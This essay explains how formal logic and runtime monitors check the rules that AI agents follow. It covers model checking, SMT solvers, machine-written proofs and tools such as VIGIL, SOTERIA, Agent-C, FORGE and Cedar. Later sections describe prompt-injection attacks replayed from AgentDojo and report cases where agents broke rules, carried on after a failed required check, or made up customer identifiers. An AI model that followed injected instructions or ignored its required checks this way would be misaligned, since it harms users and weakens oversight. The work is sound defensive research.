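| One satellite, any of three thrusters may fail | 8 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
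| Leader of four satellites, changing formation | 4 | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The property differs from row to row, which also affects the number of states. The work exposed faults that simulation and testing had missed. For example, if a report of a broken thruster arrived after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre, the agent had no suitable plan.

### State explosion

A system with k yes-or-no variables can have up to 2^k states, a growth known as state explosion. Inputs cause the same growth. With two inputs, the checker must try four combinations after each action, and with eight it must try 256. Dennis and colleagues therefore limited the inputs by hand in most of their experiments. Their satellites could occupy seven positions, but the single-satellite checks in the table covered only the middle one.

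Long formulas cause state explosion too. An LTL model checker turns the formula into an automaton and runs it alongside the system, so their state counts multiply. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove that a satellite reaches its position if every thruster fault is repairable. Stating this assumption for all three thrusters made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time, so they stated it for one thruster and assumed that the other two never fail. In predicate logic the assumption is a single line beginning "for every thruster", but grounding it would produce the same large automaton.

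One way to reduce the problem is symbolic model checking, which represents sets of states by formulas. For instance, the formula *approved_A* describes half of all combinations of values, however many other variables there are. Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke, Kenneth McMillan and colleagues developed the method around 1990 and used it to check a system with more than 10²⁰ states. AJPF can't use symbolic model checking because it executes the program one state at a time. In the table, it took between 0.15 and 1.2 seconds per state.

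A designer can also check agents separately, so the checker never has to explore their combined states. Dennis and colleagues verified that a searching robot sends a message when it finds a human, and that a lifting robot frees the human when it receives such a message. If messages arrive, these two results entail that the robots succeed as a team, at least according to the lifting robot's beliefs.

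### Choosing the propositions

Someone has to decide which facts the propositions stand for. A satellite's sensors produce numbers, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, but the agent reasons with statements such as "thruster x is broken". A separate component translates the numbers into statements. Dennis and colleagues read through its code by hand to list every belief it could pass to the agent, and they suggest automating this step so that nobody overlooks an input.

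Some values come from an unlimited set, such as the new name that the satellite's software generates for each flight plan. The agent only passes this name on and never examines it, so Dennis and colleagues used a single placeholder, *plan*, for all of them. Doing the same for orders in the shop would be a mistake, because an approval of order A would be indistinguishable from an approval of order B.

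The designer must also decide when inputs can change. To limit the search, Dennis and colleagues assumed that the agent reasons instantly and that its inputs change only when it acts. A similar check of the refund agent wouldn't cover a manager who withdraws an approval while the agent is still deciding. However, the checks did include some unlikely situations, such as a driver who brakes and accelerates at once, which the car's agent had to cope with even though it makes sense only if a sensor is faulty.

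In the car example, the agent receives "safe" as a ready-made proposition. Another team had worked out the formula for a safe distance and used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that cars which keep to it don't collide. That proof covers any number of cars on any number of lanes, which no finite list of propositions could do. According to Dennis and colleagues, such proofs give more general results than model checking but usually require a lot of time and highly skilled users. The two methods complement each other in this example because the proof covers the motion of the cars and the model checker covers the agent's decisions.

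### Running the specification itself

A designer can avoid comparing a program with its specification by letting the agent execute the specification, as in Concurrent MetateM. *Exploring the Future with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Fisher and Ghidini, 2008) explains that such an agent has to backtrack and try another option when it can't satisfy all its rules. This moves the work to run time. The agent can't backtrack past a message it has sent to others, and a refund agent couldn't backtrack past a payment.

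The search takes more computation when agents have beliefs about beliefs. An agent that reasons about its own beliefs and those of one other agent has two sets of beliefs to consider at the first level, four at the second and 2ⁿ at the n-th. Fisher and Ghidini therefore set a maximum depth, below which the agent treats every statement of the form "i believes φ" as false. As a result, it may wrongly conclude that an agent doesn't believe something.

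### Solvers that change their answer

Many tools for verifying programs translate the program and its specification into predicate logic and pass the result to an SMT solver, a program that tests the satisfiability of formulas that may also involve theories such as arithmetic. Quantifiers are the main difficulty. The solver has to guess which objects to put in place of the variables, and each guess can produce new candidates. Suppose the description of the shop includes

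∀o (order(o) → order(next(o)))

The solver can derive *order(next(A))* from *order(A)*, then *order(next(next(A)))*, and so on. The proof may need only one instance of some other formula, but the solver can run out of time before deriving it.

Which instances the solver tries first depends on details such as the order of the formulas and the names of the symbols. A proof that used to take a second may therefore no longer finish after a designer renames a variable.

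Yi Zhou, Jay Bosamiya and colleagues measured this instability in 2023 with a tool called Mariposa. They took solver queries from existing verification projects, renamed symbols, shuffled the formulas and changed the solver's random seed. These changes don't affect whether a formula is satisfiable, but they changed whether the solver succeeded on a few per cent of the queries. A large project makes thousands of queries, so it can easily have a hundred unstable ones. Small edits also change the running time of SAT solvers, but a SAT solver with enough time and memory always reaches the right answer.

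### Invariants supplied by hand

To prove a rule for any number of orders, a designer usually needs an invariant, and the rule itself is often too weak to serve as one. Suppose the refund agent puts approved orders in a queue and later pays whatever is in the queue. The designer wants to prove

∀o (refunded(o) → approved_so_far(o))

Consider a state in which the agent has refunded nothing and order B is in the queue without approval. The rule is true in this state, but the agent's next action is to pay B, which makes it false. The attempt to show that every action preserves the rule therefore fails. The shop can never get into this state, but the prover has no way of knowing that until the designer adds

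∀o (queued(o) → approved_so_far(o))

Every action preserves the two formulas together. A real system may need dozens of such added formulas, and finding them requires understanding why the system works. A model checker for a finite system doesn't need them because it computes which states the system can reach. For infinite systems, no algorithm can always find an invariant that a machine can then check. If one could, it would be able to identify every two-counter machine that never halts, which no algorithm can do.

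### Recasting Paxos

Designers can avoid unreliable solvers by keeping every check inside a decidable fragment, but this takes work too. Oded Padon, Giuliano Losa, Mooly Sagiv and Sharon Shoham did this in 2017 for Paxos, a protocol that lets a group of computers agree on one value even if some fail. They wanted to prove, using only checks in EPR, that the computers never decide on two different values, however many computers and voting rounds there are. EPR is a decidable fragment that restricts the use of "there exists" after "for all".

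Paxos depends on majorities, and counting votes takes arithmetic. Padon and colleagues replaced the counting with objects called quorums and a single axiom, that any two quorums have a computer in common:

∀q ∀r ∃n (member(n, q) ∧ member(n, r))

This formula leads from quorums to computers, which is harmless as long as no other formula leads back.

Rounds were harder. A computer leaves a round by answering a message from a later one, so "n has left round r" means that there is a later round in which n has answered. This leads from rounds to rounds, just as the refund rule leads from times to times. Padon and colleagues added a relation *left_round(n, r)*, which the protocol updates with every answer, and rewrote the model to use it. The relation *approved_so_far* does the same job for refunds. A machine also checked the rewriting, so the proof doesn't depend on a person updating the relation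 correctly.

"Paxos Made EPR" verifies Paxos and five variants in a decidable fragment of first-order logic. Three of the variants had never been formally verified before. When an invariant is wrong, the solver can return a finite counterexample. The designer still has to find the invariants and choose the extra relations, so using a decidable fragment mainly saves the time people would spend dealing with solver time-outs.

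### From seL4 to machine-written proofs

Designers who need more than an automatic solver can manage use a proof assistant, which checks every step of a proof that someone else has written. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified with Isabelle in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Klein and colleagues also reported that one new feature, which affected less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year to verify.

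Even a proof about a small model used to take weeks. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, from the blockchain developers at category.xyz, describes a proof that any transaction their system accepts will be able to pay its fees when it runs. The proof, written in Rocq, another proof assistant, took four person-weeks in July 2025, when language models were still of limited help. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code completed a surprising number of complex steps by itself, but still needed a person to manage the project.

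Language models can now write very long proofs with little supervision. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how Claude formalised a recent result in financial mathematics, writing more than 100,000 lines of Isabelle in three weeks on a single subscription. Traytel, a computer scientist who claims to know almost nothing about the subject, mostly encouraged Claude to keep going. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude produced a computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

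The largest results about software are in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for each of 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs hold within a model of the processor and of Linux.

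The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, 900 times as many as for seL4. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

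These proofs show how quantifiers can replace case-by-case checking. An input of 64 MB has about 500 million bits, so a truth table for the inputs alone would have around 2^500,000,000 rows, which is finite but far too many to check. A proof can instead cover inputs of every length at once by showing that one pass through a loop is safe whatever happened in earlier passes.

Some projects still rely on experts. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on an x86 processor. The team combined language models with expert guidance and, like Anthropic, worked on the compiled program so that nobody has to trust the compiler.

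### What cheaper proofs change

Designers can accept a proof from a language model without trusting the model. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model makes things up, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine separately.

This weakens one practical argument for propositional logic. When a proof took person-years, it often made sense to simplify a rule until a model checker could handle it. If a machine can write the proof in days, the designer can leave the refund rule in its natural form, with a quantifier over orders, and have the machine write a new proof whenever the software changes. Finding invariants and recasting protocols should also take less work, since a language model can propose them and a checker can test them.

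Predicate logic remains undecidable even when proofs take less work to produce. A language model combined with a proof checker is still a computer program, so by Church and Turing's result there are questions in predicate logic it will never answer.

The designer can ask the model to look for a proof and a counterexample at the same time. This works well for crashes, where a single input is enough to prove the fault, as the hundreds of bugs show. It works less well for consistency, because showing that the shop's three requirements about senior employees are consistent means thinking of an infinite staff and proving that it meets them. A language model could do this for a simple case, but no method does it for every consistent set of rules.

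### Errors outside the proof

A correct proof can still leave a program with serious bugs. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes how an AI converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean and proved the following theorem, here in simplified notation:

∀d ∀l ∀m (size(d) ≤ m → decompress(compress(d, l), m) = d)

One compression library has a proof in Lean that, for any compression level and size limit, compressing and then decompressing data within the limit gives back the original. The theorem covers only files that the library itself has compressed, so it does not protect against a file that an attacker has made by hand. *Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me, quoted in jmason.ie, 2026) reports that fuzz-testing the library found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker disable the program, and was in a part for which nobody had written a specification.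 The other was a memory error in Lean's own runtime, and the proofs rely on that runtime being correct.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. In one case they discuss, Boris Cherny of Anthropic asked Claude to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs, but argue that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct, because a proof only covers its own model and specification. Both work for verification firms, or at least publish on one's blog, and have an interest in expert specifications being needed, but the zlib bugs support their point.

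### How people misread formulas

Short formulas are easy to get wrong. Ben Greenman, Sam Saarinen, Tim Nelson and Shriram Krishnamurthi reported in 2022 on tests in which people translated between English and LTL and judged whether traces satisfied formulas. The same misunderstandings kept recurring. Two of them would affect the refund rule:

- People leave out "always". The formula *refund → once approved* applies only to the first step of a run, so it permits any refund from the second step on.
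- People expect "p until q" to allow that q never happens. But *(¬refund) until approved* is false of a run in which no approval ever comes, even if the agent refunds nothing.

The word "only" is easy to mistranslate into any logic. In a 2008 study of a large collection of students' translations into logic, Dave Barker-Plummer and colleagues found that they had particular difficulty telling "if" from "if and only if". A designer who writes *refund ↔ approved* for "refund only if approved" also requires a refund at every step where a manager gives approval.

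Experts can also write the wrong formula. Dennis and colleagues wanted to verify that the lead agent, which directs the satellites, never believes it has assigned one of them to two positions at once. As printed, their formula requires that if the leader believes satellite 1 is on the left, it doesn't believe that the satellite is both in the middle and on the right. Only a belief in all three positions would violate this, so a leader that believes satellite 1 is on the left and in the middle satisfies it. The formula needs "or" where it has "and". This may be only a misprint, but a model checker would report success for the weaker formula without warning.

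### How language models mistranslate

Language models can write both specifications and proofs, but a proof checker cannot reject a specification for having the wrong meaning. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, had the right meaning.

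The lower figure matches GPT-4o's result on Planetarium, a benchmark that Max Zuo and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4o's translations were grammatical in 96.1% of cases, and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve. So in about 70% of cases, a planner would have produced a valid plan for the wrong problem.

These figures are a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4o. They also concern descriptions of a starting state and a goal, which consist mostly of facts about named objects, so quantifiers can't explain most of the errors. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

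No study seems to have had people or language models translate the same rules into both propositional and predicate logic. A fair comparison would be difficult. Translators might well make fewer mistakes in propositional formulas, which have no variables to confuse. But tests of translation into LTL often supply the propositions in advance, so they can't detect errors in choosing them, such as losing the connection between a refund and its order.

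## Rules for agents built on language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test formal rules on language-model agents that look up orders, move money and send email. None compares the same rules written in both logics, but some come close by measuring what changes when a rule can refer to a particular payee, file or reservation.

### Replaying recorded attacks

AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Its creators published recordings of thousands of runs, with labels for whether each attack succeeded. Kekatos and colleagues checked these recordings against temporal rules. They ran no agents during the study, so they could apply different rules to the same behaviour.

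They began with five general rules, which require an agent to get approval before it deletes something, switches off a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes a device's settings. A program sorted the tools into these classes by keywords in their names, such as "delete" or "transfer". In the recordings of GPT-4o, at least one rule flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks and 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. Because there were so few harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%.

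On paper, these rules are in predicate logic. The one about money is

always, for all a, (moves_money(a) → once approved(a))

but none of the 6,899 recorded runs contained an approval. In AgentDojo the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so nobody can approve what the agent proposes. "Once approved(a)" is therefore always false, and the rule reduces to the propositional "always ¬moves_money". Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would give the same verdicts. The effect is worst in banking, where ordinary customers also want to pay people. There the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

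Now take two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run the money goes to a supplier who appears in the account's history. In the other it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. A rule about payees can tell them apart:

always, for all p, (transfer(p) → once known_payee(p))

Here *known_payee(p)* means that p appears as a sender or recipient in the account data. Kekatos and colleagues tested this rule and a similar one for email, comparing each with the general rule it replaces.

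| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: no transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfers only to known payees | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work: no sending out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work: email only to known contacts | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule needs its variable to distinguish the two example runs. In each run, the agent saw some known payee before the transfer, so the propositional formula "always (transfer → once known_payee)" is true of both. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of the quantifier, because the payee rule also replaces approvals, which never appear in the recordings, with payees, which often do. Kekatos and colleagues did not test a propositional version of the payee rule.

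The banking figures for harmless runs are also less precise than they look because they come from only 25 runs. The general rule flagged 11 of these and the payee rule flagged 6. To get a larger sample, Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 harmless banking runs from many models. The payee rule cleared 75 runs that the general rule had flagged, and flagged none that the general rule had cleared. McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where two methods disagree, gave p = 5.3 × 10⁻²³.

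That number overstates the evidence. The payee rule can only flag a transfer that the general rule flags too, so every disagreement had to go in the same direction. The 700 runs also come from 28 sets of recordings with 25 runs each, apparently of the same tasks, so they are far from independent. The pooled runs do show that the improvement isn't limited to GPT-4o, though it is smaller on average, about 11 percentage points instead of 20.

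Even the better rules raise too many false alarms to be used for blocking actions automatically. When Kekatos and colleagues included both in the full set of five rules, the share of harmless banking and office runs with at least one alarm fell only from 40.8% to 32.4%.

Approvals are common in other settings. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for airlines and shops in which the agent must get the customer's confirmation before it changes anything. In 52.5% of them, the customer gave explicit permission before the change. A rule like the refund rule could be applied to these recordings, but they can't be used to measure how well it detects attacks because τ-bench contains none. In any setting, the monitor also requires a reliable record of events.

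### Unfolding quantifiers over a trace

Companies publish "skills" for agents, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. The instructions often contain rules, such as "validate a file before using it". *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that enforces such rules. Its policy language has a few fixed forms, including one that forbids an event of one kind unless an event of another kind came earlier. A rule can use a variable to require that the two events share a value.

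The solver never sees a quantifier, because at any moment the trace is finite and the quantifiers range only over its events. Suppose a manager has approved order A, the agent has looked up order B, and the agent now proposes to refund B. "For every event" becomes one condition for each of the three events. The first two aren't refunds, so their conditions are true. The condition for the third is

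refund₃ → ((approval₁ ∧ order₁ = order₃) ∨ (approval₂ ∧ order₂ = order₃))

where the subscripts number the events. The trace supplies the facts: event 1 concerns A, event 3 concerns B, and event 2 isn't an approval. Both alternatives are false, so the condition contradicts the facts and the SMT solver answers "unsatisfiable". It also returns a minimal set of conditions that contradict the facts, in this case just the one for event 3, and so the monitor knows which call to block.

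Checking a recorded trace against a rule that compares pairs of events always gives an answer. It takes at most one comparison per pair, or 4,950 for a trace of 100 events. The recorded facts already determine whether every part of the formula is true, so the solver only checks the trace and does not test whether the shop's rules are consistent.

The language is still narrower than predicate logic. As Li and colleagues define it, a rule has one variable, which occurs once in the description of each event. A rule can therefore require an approval of the same order or an approval for the same card, but it can't require one approval to match both. Two separate rules would not be enough, since one approval could match the order and another the card.

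Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, which they had labelled partly by hand. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, which check one proposed call at a time, and with a language model given the whole trace.

| System | Violations caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

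VIGIL's lead almost disappeared on two benchmarks where a single call is usually enough to reveal a violation. Its F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed violations and false alarms, was 0.1 points higher than the next best system's on AgentDojo and 0.3 points higher on SafeAgentBench, a benchmark for household robots. So the richer language matters mainly for rules that connect several events.

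An experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to comparing the two logics. They removed the step that extracts the arguments of each call, so that rules could mostly refer only to the kind of call. Such rules are essentially propositional. The share of violations caught fell from 95.8% to 63.9%, and the share of harmless runs flagged rose from 10.0% to 16.2%. The experiment probably exaggerates the difference between the logics, though, because it also removed fixed values, such as one forbidden folder, which a designer could easily turn into a proposition.

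VIGIL's errors had little to do with the logic. It missed one violation because a script wrote an archive and deleted the original file internally, so neither action appeared in the trace. It wrongly flagged a change to a single calendar event because the language model that translates the rules had dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes. The solver took 0.27 seconds per run on average, compared with about four seconds for the translation.

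Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 of them. In one case, the software company Databricks had instructed the agent to stop if its command-line tool was out of date. The version check did not give the required result, but the agent carried on.

### Proving a plan before acting

A monitor can check each call only when the agent proposes it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan first, and tries to prove that the plan obeys the rules before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a small program with steps, tool calls and branches that depend on the results. Under one of the airline rules, the agent may cancel a reservation only after a check on that same reservation has found that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights.

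VIGIL's method isn't enough for this, since nobody knows yet what the tools will return. The proof has to cover every possible result. He and colleagues use Dafny, a program verifier that relies on an SMT solver. For the proof only, they add a log for each kind of call that the rules mention. Each entry contains the step number, the arguments and the result. The airline rule then becomes a statement that must be true wherever the plan can end:

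for every entry i in the log of cancellations, there is an entry j in the log of flight checks with an earlier step, the same reservation and the result "true".

In their example, the agent plans to look up a reservation, work out how long ago the customer booked, and cancel if it was within 24 hours. No path through this plan includes a flight check. On the path that cancels, the second log is empty, so there is no suitable j and the proof fails. The agent then receives a message identifying the broken rule and can retry up to eight times.

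The solver may also fail to find a proof for a correct plan, because the formulas contain quantifiers. He and colleagues reduce the risk by rejecting plans with loops and by giving the solver ten seconds for each state of the plan. If some rules remain unproved, the agent proceeds with a warning, and a monitor checks every call. The monitor loops through the recorded calls and needs no solver.

The test covered 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 43 with files, documents and similar tools. He and colleagues wrote 98 rules, which took a few hours for each of the three groups. With SOTERIA, none of four language models broke a rule, because the monitor blocks any call that would break the rules used for scoring. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

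The share of tasks that agents completed without a violation is more informative. With SOTERIA, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 88.0% on the airline tasks and 90.4% on the shop tasks, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% with the best alternative. On the third group, it reached only 18.6%, compared with 11.6% with the best alternative.

The proofs themselves seem to account for little of this. He and colleagues added the parts of SOTERIA one at a time on the airline tasks and measured the same share:

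| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 44% | 32% |
| With proofs | 46% | 32% |
| With proofs and ready-made partial plans | 50% | 38% |
| With all these and the monitor | 60% | 62% |

The monitor made the largest difference. It evaluates predicate rules on a finite trace, where undecidability isn't a problem. The order in which the parts were added may have favoured the monitor, since adding it first would have left less for the other parts to do. The results also vary between runs. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

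Proofs have one advantage over monitors for rules about what an agent must do later. Suppose an agent must read every file back after writing it. A monitor can't detect a violation until the task ends, but a proof can show beforehand that every path through the plan to a successful end includes reading the file back.

### Facts that aren't in the trace

Some rules depend on facts that the agent may never look up. In τ-bench's shop, for example, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Agent-C, a monitor by Kamath and colleagues, checks such rules with functions that read the shop's data. A developer writes *payment_method_same(order, payment)*, and the rule allows a refund only if this function returns "true" or the refund goes to a gift card.

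The solver treats the function's result as a value, so the rule is easy to check, but the solver can't find a contradiction that depends on how the function works. A link between objects is also easy to lose. As printed, the formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so another part of the system has to make sure that the card already belongs to the customer.

Under Kamath and colleagues' rule for reading orders, the agent must identify the customer by email before looking up an order, and that customer must be the order's owner. The propositional rule "identify the customer before looking up an order" doesn't link the customer to the order, so it would let anyone with an account read other people's orders.

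If a proposed call breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the language model try again. It can discard just the faulty part of the call if the model is open, but has to request a new call if the model is closed. Compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed in compliance with the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

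### Rules about influence

Datalog can define a chain of influence of unlimited length, which first-order formulas can't. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses Datalog in a monitor called FORGE. One FORGE policy blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and secret data have influenced the email, directly or through other messages and tools.

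Evaluating Datalog rules on a finite set of facts always produces a decision. In tests with 32 agents running at once, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

The recursion probably matters most when several agents work together. FORGE assumes that everything in a language model's context has influenced its next message. For a single agent, "influenced by" therefore means nearly the same as "came earlier in the conversation", which the operator "once" can express.

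Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on a medical research system with five kinds of agent. An agent needs approval before it reads data on drug labels, and the approval is valid only for that agent's current session. Without FORGE, the agents read the data without approval 40 times in 15 runs. With FORGE they never did, and they still reached the correct answer in all 15 runs.

Palumbo and colleagues wrote two policies for the AgentDojo benchmark in the same language. One blocks important actions as soon as the agent's context contains untrusted text. The other checks whether the user asked for each action and where its target came from. Both ran on top of a simple defence that repeats the user's request.

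| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| With the policy about the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| With the policy about each action | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The policy about each action stopped about as many attacks as the other and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. Both policies are written in Datalog, so the difference comes from what they refer to. This agrees with the banking results, where a rule about the particular payee gave fewer false alarms than a rule about transfers in general. But even the better policy lowered the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks by 21 percentage points.

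### Amazon's Cedar

Amazon created Cedar, a much smaller language, for access control. A Cedar policy permits or forbids a request depending on who makes it, what action they want, which resource it concerns, and the attributes of all these. Its designers left out features such as loops so that a solver can analyse the policies. For example, a company can check whether a new policy permits anything the old one forbade.

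Amazon also uses Cedar for agents. Its AgentCore service can check an agent's tool calls against Cedar policies before they reach the tools.

Cedar can express part of the refund rule. A policy can forbid refunding any order that lacks the attribute "approved". This covers every order without listing them, so Cedar goes beyond propositional logic. But a policy can't refer to earlier requests. Li et al. and Palumbo et al. both give this as the reason access-control languages are not enough for agents, although neither group tested Cedar.

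The shop can work around this by having its own software set the attribute whenever a manager approves an order. This works like the relation *approved_so_far*, which brought the refund rule into a decidable fragment. It has the same weakness, because analysing the policies doesn't show whether the software sets the attribute correctly. If each refund needs a new approval, the software must also remove the attribute after each payment. For a rule about untrusted text, the software would also have to track the text's influence, which would leave most of the specification outside Cedar.

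### When blocking an action doesn't finish the task

Even if a monitor blocks every forbidden action, the agent may still fail to complete its task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah (2026) measured this on τ-bench's airline and shop tasks with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The safeguards blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks without breaking a rule. After a blocked action, GPT-OSS-20B recovered in 21% of cases on simpler tasks, and recovery was close to zero on complex shop tasks. Sah calls the extra conversation and computing that the safeguards require the "verifier tax".

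Most of the tasks that agents completed by breaking a rule involved customer identifiers that the models had made up. A rule that identifiers must come from an earlier lookup addresses this, but it would not help the agent recover after being blocked. The rule needs a variable because the lookup must be of the same customer.

Stronger models seem to recover better from blocked actions. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When FORGE blocks an action, it tells the agent why. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks, although Gemini did slightly worse, and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. On the airline tasks where FORGE blocked an action, success rose by 31 percentage points. How much enforcing rules reduces task success therefore depends on the model, and probably also on how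 well the monitor explains its decisions.

All this evidence is thin. In their review, Dantas and colleagues note that the verifier tax finding comes from a single study that nobody has independently replicated, and they give most of the field's main claims the lowest rating for certainty. Their systematic search ended in May 2026, before VIGIL, SOTERIA and the study of AgentDojo recordings appeared. But in each of these studies the researchers tested their own system or rules, mostly on the same few benchmarks about airlines, shops, banks and offices.

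## The argument for restricting the language

Amazon's designers left loops and other features out of Cedar so that a solver could analyse its policies. *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006) likewise advises people who publish on the Web to choose the least powerful language that suits the purpose, because programs in weak languages are easier to analyse and secure. For agents, this means writing each specification in the weakest logic that suits its purpose.

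The classic argument for such restrictions comes from knowledge representation, the branch of AI that studies how to store facts so that a program can draw conclusions from them. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, described the trade-off behind it. Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, who reject the argument, summarise it roughly like this:

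- A general-purpose system must give correct answers fast enough for the most critical uses.
- The time needed in the worst case rises steeply as the language becomes more expressive.
- Designers should therefore leave out any construct that makes the worst case too slow.

Levesque and Brachman end the 1985 paper more mildly, concluding that no language is simply better than the others and that one system can combine several.

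### A robot looking for its umbrella

Levesque and Brachman consider a system that stores sentences and has to determine whether another sentence follows from them. In predicate logic this is theorem proving, which is undecidable. A robot that needs to know where its umbrella is before acting can't let a prover run for months, as a mathematician with an open problem can.

Faster provers don't help enough, because they guarantee nothing about the worst case. A time limit guarantees some answer, but whether that answer is "unknown" then depends partly on how the prover works, not only on what the stored sentences imply. Levesque and Brachman also don't accept good average performance, since nobody could say what an average question was.

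A shop with a refund agent needs two kinds of check. Before each payment, a monitor must quickly determine whether the order has an approval, which is easy even in predicate logic if the log is complete. Checking that the rules are consistent is undecidable in predicate logic, but this check can usually run overnight. The tool by Kamath and colleagues is an exception because it tests satisfiability before each call.

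A strict demand for a fast worst case also excludes propositional logic. Levesque and Brachman note that removing the quantifiers makes the problem solvable, but apparently not in a reasonable time. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has not produced a polynomial-time algorithm either. A designer who relies on a SAT solver has therefore already accepted a tool that usually works well and would eventually finish, but could take 36 years when a robot needs an answer promptly.

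### One of these, but which?

Levesque and Brachman trace much of the difficulty to incomplete knowledge. Mathematicians use predicate logic to describe infinite collections, but most applications have finite domains, where its main use is to leave details open. For example, "Bill or George is a parent of Sue" leaves open which of them is her parent.

In one of their examples, a university database lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. If the list is complete, a program can find the number of courses by counting. Suppose instead we know that csc148 or csc149 or both are also computer science courses, and that csc373 is the only one with an odd number. This rules out csc149, so csc148 must be a computer science course and there are three in all. An ordinary database can't store the "or", and counting entries no longer gives the answer.

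Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *The Tradeoff between Expressiveness and Tractability*, use equations to show how quickly either-or statements multiply the cases to check. Suppose x − y = 1, and either x + 2y = 4 or 3x − y = 7. Solving each case gives y = 1 or y = 2, so y is positive either way. With thirty such either-or statements, this method requires solving 2³⁰ systems of equations, about a billion.

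They call a body of knowledge "vivid" if it lists every true basic fact, treats unlisted facts as false, and has exactly one name for each object. A simple program can then answer any first-order question about it by trying each object in turn. If a monitor's log records every event, it is vivid, and a program can check the refund rule against it even if the rule contains quantifiers.

The log stops being vivid if a manager writes "I approved one of this customer's two orders". If both orders cost $40, the agent can work out that the approved refund is for $40, but not which order it may refund. Each further note like this can double the number of cases. The shop can prevent this by making managers enter an order number, which restricts the data but not the language of the rules.

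### A small addition that makes checking hard

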